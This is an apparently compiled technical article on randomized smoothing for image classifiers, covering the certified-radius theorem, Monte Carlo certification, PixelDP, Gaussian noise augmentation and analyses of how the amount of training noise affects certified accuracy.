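# Gaussian noise augmentation and consistency regularization for training randomized smoothing classifiers

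## Randomized smoothing and what it asks of its base classifier

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier provably resistant to small changes in its input. It runs an ordinary trained classifier on many copies of the input, each with fresh random noise added, and returns the most common class. If that class leads by a wide enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no change to the input shorter than a certain distance can alter the answer. Most of the research concerns image classification, and most published figures come from the standard labelled datasets CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, and ImageNet, which has a thousand classes of much larger ones.

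Randomized smoothing is a defence against adversarial perturbations. Given an image x that a neural network classifies correctly, an attacker can usually compute a change δ so small that x + δ looks the same to a person, yet the network assigns it to a different class. The problem persists in newer models that combine images with language, where *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) traces the weakness mainly to the image encoder. Researchers have proposed many training methods to make networks resistant, but stronger attacks later broke most of them. An attack's failure to find a harmful perturbation does not prove that none exists. A certified defence proves that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the predicted class.

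### The smoothed classifier

The starting point is a base classifier f, which can be any function from images to classes. In practice it is a neural network. Its output F(x) is a vector of class probabilities, and f(x) is the class with the highest one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define the smoothed classifier g as

g(x) = the class c that maximizes P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

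Here ε is Gaussian smoothing noise, drawn independently for every pixel value with mean 0 and a standard deviation σ that is the same for every input. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so σ = 0.5 is heavy noise. On noisy copies of x, the base classifier predicts class c_A most often, with probability p_A (the top-class probability), and the runner-up class with probability p_B.

Distances between images are Euclidean, or ℓ2, distances, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. An ℓ2 distance of 1.0 could change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a typical noise vector at σ = 0.5 has a length of about 28, far longer than the perturbations that smoothing can certify at that noise level, which are shorter than 2. Cohen and colleagues offer the intuition that large random perturbations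 "drown out" small adversarial ones.

### The guarantee

The theorem says that g(x + δ) = c_A for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts that probability back to z, which is measured in standard deviations from the mean. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, and Φ⁻¹(p) grows without limit as p approaches 1.

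In practice most work uses a simpler form. Since p_B can be at most 1 − p_A, and Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), putting the largest possible p_B into the formula gives

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

This radius is never larger than the two-probability radius, and it certifies nothing when p_A is 1/2 or less, as *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out. At σ = 0.5, for example, an input with p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.20 has a radius of 0.18 under the two-probability formula and none under the simpler one. The loss is usually small, because f tends to give most of the remaining probability to a single runner-up class.

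The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. Noisy copies of x form a Gaussian cloud centred on x, and noisy copies of x + δ form a cloud of the same shape centred a distance ‖δ‖ away. We know only that f returns c_A on a share p_A of the first cloud, and the guarantee requires f to return c_A on more than half of the shifted cloud. The proof therefore uses the worst case, which is the base classifier that returns c_A least often on the shifted cloud among all those that return it on a share p_A of the first.

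In that worst case, the region labelled c_A consists of the points that are most likely under the first cloud relative to the shifted one. The ratio of the shifted density to the original at a point z is exp(aδᵀz + b), with a = 1/σ² and b a constant, so it depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The worst region is therefore a half-space, bounded by a flat surface perpendicular to δ. (The argument is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma from the theory of hypothesis testing.) For the half-space to contain a share p_A of the first cloud, its boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Shifting the cloud by ‖δ‖ towards that boundary leaves c_A with probability

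Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which exceeds 1/2 exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, derive the general formula differently. They prove that if a class has probability p on noisy copies of x, then Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most ‖δ‖/σ when x moves by δ. The leading class's value can fall by at most that much and a rival's can rise by at most that much, so the two values cannot meet until 2‖δ‖/σ equals the original gap between them, which gives the formula its factor of one half.

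No larger radius can be certified from p_A and p_B alone. For any δ longer than R, the half-space construction gives a base classifier that has exactly those probabilities but whose smoothed prediction changes under δ. Earlier guarantees, from the PixelDP method and from Li and colleagues, gave smaller radii for the same probabilities. For a particular network, R is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial perturbation and may fall well short of it. The two are equal when f is a two-class linear classifier, but Cohen and colleagues construct a case in which g returns the same class everywhere and the theorem certifies only an arbitrarily small radius.

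### What consistency is worth

At σ = 0.5 the simpler formula gives these radii:

| p_A | Noisy copies per 1,000 that f assigns to another class | Φ⁻¹(p_A) | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 3.09 | 1.55 |

An input with p_A = 0.5 has 500 stray copies per 1,000 and a radius of zero. Correcting 400 of them adds 0.64 to the radius, or 0.0016 per copy. Correcting nine of the last ten adds 0.38, or 0.042 per copy, which is about 26 times as much. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar comparison at σ = 1: raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 lifts the radius from 2.3 to 3.0, as large a gain as raising the radius from 0 to 0.76. A network that is right on 90% of noisy images may look good by the usual standard of accuracy, but it achieves less than half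 of the attainable radius.

The radius also scales with σ, but doubling σ doubles the radius only if p_A stays the same, and heavier noise generally lowers p_A. An input with p_A = 0.9 at σ = 0.5 has a larger radius at σ = 1 only if its p_A stays above about 0.74.

### Certification by sampling

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it with a procedure they call CERTIFY. It has become the standard one, usually with these settings:

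1. Draw 100 noisy copies of x and take the most frequent class as a guess at c_A.
2. Draw 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many f assigns to that class.
3. Convert the count into a lower bound on p_A that holds with probability at least 1 − α, where α = 0.001. The bound is a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion.
4. If the bound exceeds 1/2, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

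Step 2 draws fresh samples because reusing the samples that selected the class would bias the estimate of its probability upwards. A wrong guess in step 1 usually leads CERTIFY to abstain. For each input, CERTIFY has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a class and radius that do not hold.

Sampling takes something off the radius. If f returns the guessed class on 99,900 of the 100,000 copies, the lower bound is about 0.99865 rather than 0.999, and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 1.50 rather than 1.55. It also puts a ceiling on every radius. Suppose that f returns the guessed class on all n copies. If the true probability were p, this would happen with probability pⁿ. The lower bound is the value of p at which pⁿ equals α, namely α^(1/n), so no input can receive a radius above

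σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

With α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, α^(1/n) is about 0.99993 and the ceiling is about 3.8σ. Ten times as many samples would raise it only to about 4.3σ.

The ceiling explains the sudden drops to zero in published tables, which can look like errors. At σ = 0.25, no radius can exceed 0.95, and the share of CIFAR-10 test images that Cohen and colleagues certify falls from 25% at radius 0.75 to zero at radius 1.0. At σ = 0.12, the ceiling is 0.46, and the share falls from 60% at radius 0.25 to zero at 0.5. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, where the ceiling is 1.9, their certified share falls from 29% at radius 1.5 to zero at 2.0. These zeros reflect the number of samples and do not mean that an attacker could succeed at those distances.

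Certification is slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card, so they certified only 500 ImageNet images. With a sample that size, a certified accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about two percentage points. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify 50,000 ImageNet images at more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Prediction without a certificate is much faster, at about 0.15 seconds for an ImageNet image with 100 noisy copies. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) cut the certification step to a single pass through the network, but their guarantee bounds the average error rate over inputs and no longer holds for each input separately. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5 and radius 0.14, their method certified 56% of inputs, compared with 70% for ordinary smoothing with 2,000 samples.

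### How researchers score a smoothed classifier

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Abstentions count as failures. Published figures are approximate because each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, but the difference was negligible when Cohen and colleagues corrected for this on ImageNet. Clean accuracy is the accuracy of g on unperturbed test inputs, which is the certified accuracy at radius 0. It differs from the base classifier's accuracy on noiseless images.

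Each classifier thus has a curve of certified accuracy against radius, and the curves of two classifiers often cross. On CIFAR-10, the σ = 0.25 classifier of Cohen and colleagues has 77% clean accuracy but certifies no inputs at radius 1.0, while their σ = 1.00 classifier has 47% clean accuracy and certifies 22% of inputs at that radius. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) compares classifiers by a single number, the average certified radius (ACR), which is the mean certified radius over the test set with misclassified inputs counted as 0. The ACR equals the area under this curve.

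ACR is convenient, and many later papers rank training methods by it, but Sun and colleagues argue that the field should drop it. Their objection follows from the steepness of Φ⁻¹ near 1. On a test set split evenly between two classes, with σ = 1, a useless classifier that always returns the same class is right on half the inputs and receives the maximum radius on each of them. With 100,000 samples per input, its ACR is about 1.9, while a classifier that is right on every input with p_A = 0.9 has an ACR of at most 1.28. With only 100 samples per input, the order reverses, at 0.750 for the useless classifier and 0.756 for the other, so even the ranking can depend on the number of samples. ACR is safest to interpret alongside certified accuracies at several radii.

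### Why the training of the base classifier matters

The theorem holds for any f, regardless of its architecture or training. A network that returned the same class for every image would receive the maximum radius everywhere but be wrong on most inputs. For g to be accurate and robust, f must correctly classify nearly all noisy copies of an input, and ordinary training on clean images does little to achieve this. In thousands of dimensions, almost no samples from a Gaussian lie near its centre, so the distributions of clean and noisy images hardly overlap. The usual training set therefore contains no examples of the noisy inputs that f must classify. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists this dependence on noise-aware training as one of the two main limitations of randomized smoothing.

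Salman and colleagues raised certified accuracy by changing how they trained f. They kept the network architectures and certification procedure of Cohen and colleagues, but added noise to training images that they had first perturbed to fool the smoothed classifier. At radius 0.5, the best certified accuracy rose from 43% to 58% on CIFAR-10 and from 49% to 56% on ImageNet. The comparison somewhat favours Salman and colleagues because they chose their best results from a very large set of trained models.

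## Training on noise-corrupted inputs

The simplest way to make a base classifier reliable on noisy images is to train it on them. Gaussian noise augmentation keeps the network, labels and loss of ordinary supervised training and changes only the input. The training minimizes

E[−log F_y(x + ε)], where ε ~ N(0, σ²I),

averaged over the training images x. Here y is the true class of x, and F_y is the probability that the network gives to that class. The quantity −log F_y is the cross-entropy loss (with a natural logarithm). It is 0 when the true class has probability 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

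### The training step

Training repeats these steps, with a batch of images at a time:

1. Draw an image x and its label y, with pixel values on a 0 to 1 scale, and apply the usual random crops and flips.
2. Draw fresh noise ε from N(0, σ²I) and add it to the image.
3. Normalize each colour channel: subtract the channel's mean over the dataset and divide by its standard deviation.
4. Run the network on the result and compute the cross-entropy against y.
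5. Update the network's weights by gradient descent.

Training draws new noise each time it uses an image, so the network cannot memorize particular noisy copies. One noisy copy per image is enough at each step because the gradient of its loss is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected loss. The training noise usually has the same standard deviation σ as the smoothing noise, though it does not have to.

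Steps 2 and 3 are easy to put in the wrong order because image-classification code often normalizes images as it loads them. On CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues divide by channel standard deviations of about 0.20, which increases distances about fivefold. Noise of 0.5 added after normalization would be only about 0.1 on the pixel scale, and a certified radius of 1.0 would cover pixel changes of only about 0.2. Cohen and colleagues therefore add the noise first and make normalization the first layer of the base classifier f. The theorem still applies because it holds for any f, and the certified radius is in pixel units.

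Some implementations also clip the noisy values to the range from 0 to 1 before normalizing, as *RRISE* does. At σ = 0.5, clipping changes about a third of the noisy values of a mid-grey pixel and half of those of a black or white one. The guarantee holds with or without clipping, because clipping can also be treated as part of the base classifier f, but a network trained with clipping should also be certified with it.

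### PixelDP

Noise augmentation is decades older than randomized smoothing. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues first used it to support a robustness certificate in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018). Their method, PixelDP, was the first certified defence to work on ImageNet.

A randomized computation on a database is differentially private if changing one record barely changes the probabilities of its possible outputs, so the output reveals little about any one record. Lecuyer and colleagues treat an image as a database and its pixels as the records. If a classifier's randomized output is private in this sense, an attacker who changes the pixels slightly can change the output probabilities only slightly.

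In symbols, a randomized function A is (β, γ)-differentially private for changes of size L if, for any two images x and x′ at most L apart and any set S of outputs,

P(A(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^β P(A(x′) ∈ S) + γ.

(The usual letters are ε and δ, which here already stand for the noise and the attacker's perturbation.) Let A_k(x) be the score, between 0 and 1, that the noisy network gives to class k. The mean of such a score is the integral, over all thresholds t from 0 to 1, of the probability that the score exceeds t. Applying the inequality at every threshold gives

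E[A_k(x)] ≤ e^β E[A_k(x′)] + γ.

This limits how far an attacker can lower the leading class's mean score and how far the attacker can raise a rival's. The leading class k keeps its lead against every change of size L or less if

E[A_k(x)] > e^(2β) max_{i≠k} E[A_i(x)] + (1 + e^β)γ.

The randomness comes from a noise layer, which adds Laplace or Gaussian noise to whatever reaches it. For Gaussian noise and β of at most 1, the required standard deviation is

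σ = √(2 ln(1.25/γ)) · ΔL/β.

Δ is the sensitivity of the layers before the noise, meaning the largest factor by which they can stretch the distance between two inputs. The layers after the noise need no analysis, because no further computation on a private output can make it less private. This leaves a choice of where to put the noise layer, as long as no connection bypasses it:

- **In the image.** Nothing comes before the noise, so Δ is 1.
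- **After the first layer.** This layer is usually linear, and for ℓ2 distances Δ is the largest singular value of its matrix.
- **Deeper in the network.** The sensitivities of successive layers multiply into an increasingly loose bound, and common layers such as batch normalization do not lend themselves to one.
- **In an auto-encoder in front of the classifier.** An auto-encoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input. It is small, and it can be attached to an existing classifier.

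Lecuyer and colleagues recommend adding the noise early in the network. For most datasets, they added it after the first convolution. For ImageNet, they added it inside an auto-encoder, placed the auto-encoder in front of a pre-trained Inception-v3 network, and fine-tuned the combination for 20,000 steps.

Lecuyer and colleagues keep the noise layer on during training because certified accuracy was close to zero when they trained without it, even though the certificate depends only on the noise at prediction time. They draw noise once per image at each training step and average over many draws only at prediction. The loss and optimizer stay the same. On CIFAR-10, a training step took at most 0.66 seconds with the noise, compared with 0.65 without it.

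When noise is added inside the network, gradient descent can make it relatively smaller by enlarging the weights before it, which raises the sensitivity Δ and voids the guarantee. For ℓ2 robustness, Lecuyer and colleagues projected those weights after every gradient step to keep Δ at 1. They also removed the step that standardized each input image, because it made the sensitivity depend on the image.

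Their experiments used β = 1 and γ = 0.05, for which the formula gives a noise level of about 2.5L. Ordinary accuracy, without an attack, fell as L rose:

| Attack size L used to set the noise | Noise standard deviation (Δ = 1) | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 95.5% | 77.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 87.0% | 68.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 70.9% | 57.7% |
| 1.0 | 2.5 | 44.3% | 37.7% |

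The certified radii were small. On ImageNet, the L = 0.1 network had a certified accuracy of 59% at radius 0.09, and the L = 0.3 network had 40% at radius 0.2. The networks were much more robust to an actual attack than these radii guaranteed. When Lecuyer and colleagues attacked ImageNet images with perturbations of size 0.5, the undefended network's accuracy fell to 11%, while the L = 0.1 network's stayed above 60%. A stronger attack might have lowered accuracy further, but much of the gap came from the looseness of the guarantee.

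### What Cohen and colleagues kept and dropped

Cohen and colleagues restate the PixelDP guarantee in terms of p_A and p_B, which allows a direct comparison with their own. With p_B = 1 − p_A and σ = 0.5, the two formulas give these radii:

| p_A | PixelDP radius | Radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.28 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 0.28 | 1.55 |

Because β is at most 1, the PixelDP radius is at most 0.57σ, even for a base classifier that gives the same class on every noisy copy. Raising p_A from 0.9 to 0.999 adds less than 0.1 to the PixelDP radius but 0.9 to the tight one. Training a network to classify the last few noisy copies correctly therefore gained little under the older PixelDP guarantee.

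Cohen and colleagues removed differential privacy from the PixelDP analysis and the noise layer from inside the network. They added noise only to the image, which keeps the sensitivity Δ at 1 whatever the weights are, so training needs no projection step and the network can have any architecture. They kept the training method of Lecuyer and colleagues, which uses ordinary cross-entropy on noisy inputs, with the same noise level in training as at prediction.

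They also count votes, whereas PixelDP averages the class probabilities by default. Lecuyer and colleagues had also tried counting votes and found that certified accuracy rose, partly because the Clopper–Pearson interval for a proportion is tighter than their bounds for an average score, but accuracy under actual attack was slightly lower.

### Why a cleanly trained network fails under noise

Ordinary training includes no noisy examples. The distance between a noisy copy and its clean image is the length of the noise vector, which is about σ√d because each of the d pixel values adds σ² on average to the squared length. In high dimensions this length hardly varies. For CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, its mean is 27.7 and its standard deviation is 0.35. Almost every noisy copy therefore lies in a thin shell about 28 units from the clean image, and high accuracy on clean test images is no evidence about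 how the network behaves there.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* shows that certified accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet drops sharply when networks are trained without noise.

A network can cope with random changes of length 28 but have a certified radius of only about 1, because random noise is spread over all 3,072 dimensions. Along any single direction, the noise has a standard deviation of σ, or 0.5, while an attacker can put the whole perturbation into the direction where the decision boundary is nearest. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) explain in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that for a linear classifier with error rate μ under noise, the nearest error is at a distance of exactly −σΦ⁻¹(μ). With μ = 1 − p_A, this is the certified radius. In their example, with a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, a typical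 noisy CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 units from the clean one, but the nearest error is only 0.23 away.

Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the relationship holds for them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network's error rate reached 1%, then used an attack to search for the nearest error. Most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images fell close to the linear prediction. Noise augmentation increased both the tolerated noise and the distance to the nearest error, so it also gives the unsmoothed network some resistance to attack. Adversarial training, which trains on deliberately perturbed images, had a larger effect than noise augmentation on distance but a smaller effect on noise tolerance. The distances are upper estimates because an attack can miss the nearest error.

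Larger images receive longer noise vectors. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values, so its noise at σ = 0.5 is about 194 units long. The image is no harder to recognize, because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information and the noise in them partly cancels out. Cohen and colleagues prove that a smoothed classifier for small images can be adapted to images twice as wide and high, with σ doubled, so that its predictions stay the same and its certified radii double. The adapted classifier first averages each two-by-two block of pixels, which halves the noise's standard deviation, so the original base classifier still receives noise at the original σ.

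### The older reading: noise as a smoothness penalty

Before randomized smoothing, researchers added noise to training inputs to improve accuracy on clean data. Bishop (1995) gave the standard explanation in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*. Tikhonov regularization adds a penalty to the loss for functions that change too quickly.

Bishop expands the network's output around the clean input as a Taylor series in the noise. Terms of first order average to zero because the noise has mean zero. The second-order terms contain the squared first derivatives of the output and also its second derivatives, but Bishop shows that the second-derivative part vanishes, to this order, at the minimum of the loss. For a squared-error loss (with the customary factor of 1/2), training with noise is then equivalent to training on clean inputs with the added penalty

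(σ²/2) Σ_k ‖∇F_k(x)‖²,

where ∇F_k is the gradient of the k-th output with respect to the input. For cross-entropy, each squared gradient is divided by F_k(1 − F_k).

The equivalence holds well at low noise. In *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective*, Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011) compared the two approaches on handwritten digits. A plain network had a test error of 1.82%, compared with 1.33% for noise training and 1.31% for a direct penalty on the derivatives. Their best results came from noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

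Bishop states that the expansion requires small noise, and the noise in randomized smoothing is far too large for it. Consider a two-class network that gives the true class a score 5 higher than the other class on the clean image, which corresponds to a probability of 0.993. Suppose that this margin falls in a straight line to zero at a distance of 0.2. That is a realistic distance for an undefended network: in two examples that Ford and colleagues illustrate, an attack found errors at 0.16 and 0.19. The margin then changes by 25 per unit of distance, and noise at σ = 0.5 moves it up or down with a standard deviation of 12.5. The successive terms of the expansion are:

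| | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the clean image | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| Second-order term (Bishop's penalty) | 0.0002 | 0.52 |
| Fourth-order term | 0.000003 | 19.5 |
| Actual expected loss under noise | 0.0069 | 2.9 |

At σ = 0.01 the first two terms give the right answer. At σ = 0.5 they give 0.53 where the true value is 2.9, and the next term makes the estimate much worse. A real network is even harder to approximate because its margin is not linear over 28 units. Rifai and colleagues note, as an extreme case, that a function can be perfectly flat at a training point and change abruptly right beside it, so a penalty on derivatives at that point guarantees flatness only for infinitesimal moves.

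At the noise levels used for smoothing, noise augmentation is better understood as ordinary supervised learning on a different set of images. Cohen and colleagues conclude that randomized smoothing reduces the unsolved problem of adversarial robustness to supervised learning, which is comparatively well solved.

### From cross-entropy to the top-class probability

Certification requires a high p_A for the correct class, which the training loss does not measure directly. Cohen and colleagues connect the loss to p_A in an appendix.

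**The goal.** The derivation starts from the aim of maximizing

Σ log P(f(x + ε) = y),

the sum over training images of the log-probability that f classifies a noisy copy correctly. This is a reasonable aim, but it is not the certified radius. Raising the probability of the correct class from 0.5 to 0.9 increases its logarithm by 0.59, and raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 increases it by only 0.009, about 65 times less. At σ = 0.5, the corresponding gains in radius are 0.64 and 0.38. The logarithm is nearly flat in the range where the radius is steepest. At the other end it falls without limit as the probability approaches 0, so hopeless images weigh heavily in the sum, although an image with a probability of 0.01 and one with 0.3 both usually count as failures.

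**Softmax in place of the vote.** On each noisy copy, f is either right or wrong. That outcome jumps between 1 and 0 and has no useful gradient, so the derivation replaces it with F_y(x + ε), the probability from the network's final softmax function. The objective becomes

Σ log E[F_y(x + ε)].

Probabilities approximate votes well when the network is nearly certain and poorly when it is not. With two classes, if the network gives the true class probability 0.6 on a noisy copy, the vote is correct but adds only 0.6 to the count instead of 1. If the probability is 0.4, the vote is wrong but adds 0.4 instead of 0. Because the approximation can undercount or overcount correct votes, the new objective is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the original one.

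**Jensen's inequality.** The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so

log E[F_y(x + ε)] ≥ E[log F_y(x + ε)].

The right-hand side is the negative of the cross-entropy under noise augmentation. The two sides are equal only if F_y is the same on every noisy copy, and the gap widens as F_y varies more. Minimizing the cross-entropy therefore maximizes a lower bound on the softmax objective. Cohen and colleagues conclude that it will maximize the objective itself, but the bound can peak at a different point. The bound is easier to estimate in practice, because a single noisy copy gives an unbiased estimate of it, while the left-hand side would require averaging over several copies before taking the logarithm.

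A more direct argument gives a weak guarantee. The base classifier can misclassify a copy only if F_y is 1/2 or less, and the cross-entropy on that copy is then at least log 2, or about 0.69. The share of misclassified copies therefore cannot exceed the mean cross-entropy divided by 0.69. For example, a mean loss of 0.0069 ensures a p_A of at least 0.99. In practice the loss stays much higher. At σ = 0.5, the smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues fails on about a third of the CIFAR-10 test images. On each of those images, f is wrong on roughly half of the noisy copies or more. These errors alone bring the average test loss to at least about 0.12.

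### Two classifiers that cross-entropy ranks the wrong way round

At such losses, a lower cross-entropy does not always mean a larger radius. For example, two base classifiers could be given the same image, with two classes and σ = 0.5. Classifier A gives the true class a probability of 0.6 on every noisy copy, while classifier B gives it 0.99 on 80% of the copies and 0.2 on the other 20%.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
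|---|---|---|
| Original goal: log P(f is correct) | log 1 = 0 | log 0.8 = −0.22 |
| After the softmax step: log E[F_y] | log 0.6 = −0.51 | log 0.832 = −0.18 |
| After Jensen's inequality: E[log F_y] | −0.51 | −0.33 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| p_A | 1 | 0.8 |
| Certified radius | 1.9 (the sampling ceiling) | 0.42 |

B has the lower loss, yet A's certified radius is more than four times as large. A has low confidence on every noisy copy but always predicts the correct class, and the certificate depends only on the predicted classes. The original objective correctly ranks A first. The softmax step reverses this order because it penalizes A's low confidence and gives B partial credit for its wrong predictions. Jensen's inequality shifts the comparison back towards A, because B's probabilities vary from copy to copy and A's do not, but the shift is too small to restore the order.

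The example overstates the problem in one respect, because A's high loss comes entirely from low confidence, which further training could correct. Multiplying A's raw class scores by ten would leave its votes unchanged and cut its loss to 0.02, while the same change would raise B's loss to 2.8. A network that could set its confidence separately for each image could therefore lower its loss by moving from B's pattern to a more confident version of A's.

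A real network is more constrained than that, because it uses the same weights to score all images. Heavy noise also makes many images ambiguous. If a noisy image has a 60% probability of belonging to the true class given everything visible in it, the expected cross-entropy is lowest when the network assigns that class a probability of exactly 0.6. Low confidence can therefore persist at the end of training, and the loss still penalizes it on noisy copies where the vote is already right. Cohen and colleagues suspected that noise augmentation left room for improvement, and suggested training the base classifier to maximize the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy at a chosen radius.

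## When noise training helps, and how much noise to train with

Most researchers who use randomized smoothing assume that the base classifier must be trained on noisy images and that the training noise should equal the smoothing noise σ. Experiments on image datasets strongly support the first assumption. The second is a good default, but unequal noise levels gave lower error in some experiments. Neither assumption holds for every conceivable dataset.

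### Smoothing a network that never saw noise

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* compares networks trained with and without noise, using the standard certification procedure with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies per image. The certified accuracies were:

| Dataset and training | Radius 0 | Radius 0.12 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
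| CIFAR-10, clean images | 8.4% | 6.2% | 4.8% | 0.8% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, noisy images | 63.4% | 58.4% | 51.8% | 41.4% | 21.8% |
| ImageNet, clean images | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0% |
| ImageNet, noisy images | 56.5% | 55.4% | 52.7% | 45.4% | 34.6% |

A classifier that always predicted "cat" would be right on 10% of the CIFAR-10 test images, with the maximum radius of 1.9 on each. The network trained on clean images did worse than this at every radius; it could fall below 10% because abstentions count as failures. On ImageNet, a constant classifier would score 0.1%, and the network trained on clean images scored 0.4%.

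Other smoothing methods did little better with clean-trained networks. Five alternatives in the same comparison reached a clean accuracy of 7% to 13% on CIFAR-10 without noise training and 61% to 83% with it. Laplace and uniform noise, which give guarantees for a different distance (the sum of the absolute pixel changes), also did poorly with clean-trained networks. Their certified accuracy at radius 0.5 in that distance was 10% to 13% without noise training and 56% to 70% with it. The paper's own method can certify clean-trained networks, but it approximates the effect of the noise instead of sampling it.

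In *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) varied the noise level on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, MNIST (handwritten digits) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). For each dataset, they compared two networks with the same architecture, one trained with noise and one without, and classified each image by a vote over 10,000 noisy copies. They measured accuracy on clean test images and under an attack that Salman and colleagues designed for smoothed classifiers, but they did not measure certified accuracy.

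Accuracy eventually collapsed for both kinds of network as σ rose, but at a lower σ for those trained without noise. The clean-trained networks lost their clean accuracy at about the noise levels where smoothing began to protect against the attack.

Using only light noise does not solve the problem. For a linear classifier, the certified radius is the distance from the image to the decision boundary, so if the boundary is 0.2 away, the radius is 0.2 whether σ is 0.1 or 0.5. A larger radius requires training that moves the boundary further away.

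Gao and colleagues also attacked noise-trained networks without smoothing them. These networks were about as accurate under attack as the smoothed versions, especially at low noise. Much of the practical resistance to attack therefore seems to come from the training, although only the smoothed classifier's vote provides a guarantee. The comparison is imperfect because the two versions faced different attacks.

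### Training noise above or below σ

In an appendix, Cohen and colleagues trained base classifiers at several noise levels and smoothed them all with σ = 0.50, the only smoothing level they tested in this experiment. Certified accuracy was highest when the training noise was also 0.50. Too little training noise seemed to lower it more than too much.

Training with too much noise is easier to correct for than training with too little, because noise can be added to an image but not removed exactly. Suppose that a network trained at 1.0 receives images with noise of 0.5. Adding fresh noise of √(1.0² − 0.5²), or about 0.87, gives it exactly the kind of image it saw in training. The smoothing theorem allows this step because it also holds for random base classifiers. The network's p_A is then the same as at σ = 1.0, but the radius is half as large because it is proportional to σ. A network trained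 at 0.25 can't be corrected this way at σ = 0.5.

The features the network learns probably matter as well. To classify a very noisy image, a network must combine evidence from large areas, and this still works when the noise is lighter. A network trained with light noise can rely on fine detail that heavier noise destroys.

### When noise training raises the error

Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, ask whether noise training would help a network that learned perfectly from its training data. They consider two classes, 0 and 1, and write h(x) for the probability that input x belongs to class 1. A perfect learner trained on clean data returns class 1 wherever h(x) is at least 1/2. After training with noise of size s, it returns class 1 wherever the average of h over the noise,

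E[h(x + ε)],

is at least 1/2. Smoothing then takes a majority vote of this classifier over noise of size σ. The cost of the whole procedure is the excess risk:

excess risk = P(g(X) ≠ Y) − P(f₀(X) ≠ Y).

X is a random clean input, Y is its label, and f₀ is the classifier trained on clean inputs and used without smoothing. Noise training helps if some s above 0 gives a lower excess risk than s = 0 at the same σ.

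Whether noise training helps, and how much noise to use, depends on what Pal and Sulam call the interference distance, which measures how far apart the separate regions of class 1 lie. They prove that training with any amount of noise gives a higher error than training with none if the class-1 regions are spheres, the training and smoothing noise are each spread evenly over a ball, and the gap between any two spheres is larger than the radius of either ball.

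The harm comes from shrinking class regions. Suppose inputs have label 1 with probability 0.6 inside a class-1 region and never outside one. After noise training, a point remains in class 1 only if at least 83% (0.5/0.6) of the noise around it falls inside the region. In one dimension, with noise spread evenly up to 0.1 in each direction, the region loses 0.067 at each end. In higher dimensions, the smoothing vote shrinks the region again, because more than half of the noise around a point on a sphere's surface falls outside the sphere. The other class-1 regions are too far away to add votes that would offset the loss.

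Pal and Sulam extend the shrinkage argument to regions of any shape. They place a ball inside each region, reduce its radius by one amount for the training noise and another for the smoothing noise, and add up the share of the data that the reduced balls contain. The excess risk is at most 1 minus that share. This bound grows with the training noise level s, so noise training seems harmful in general.

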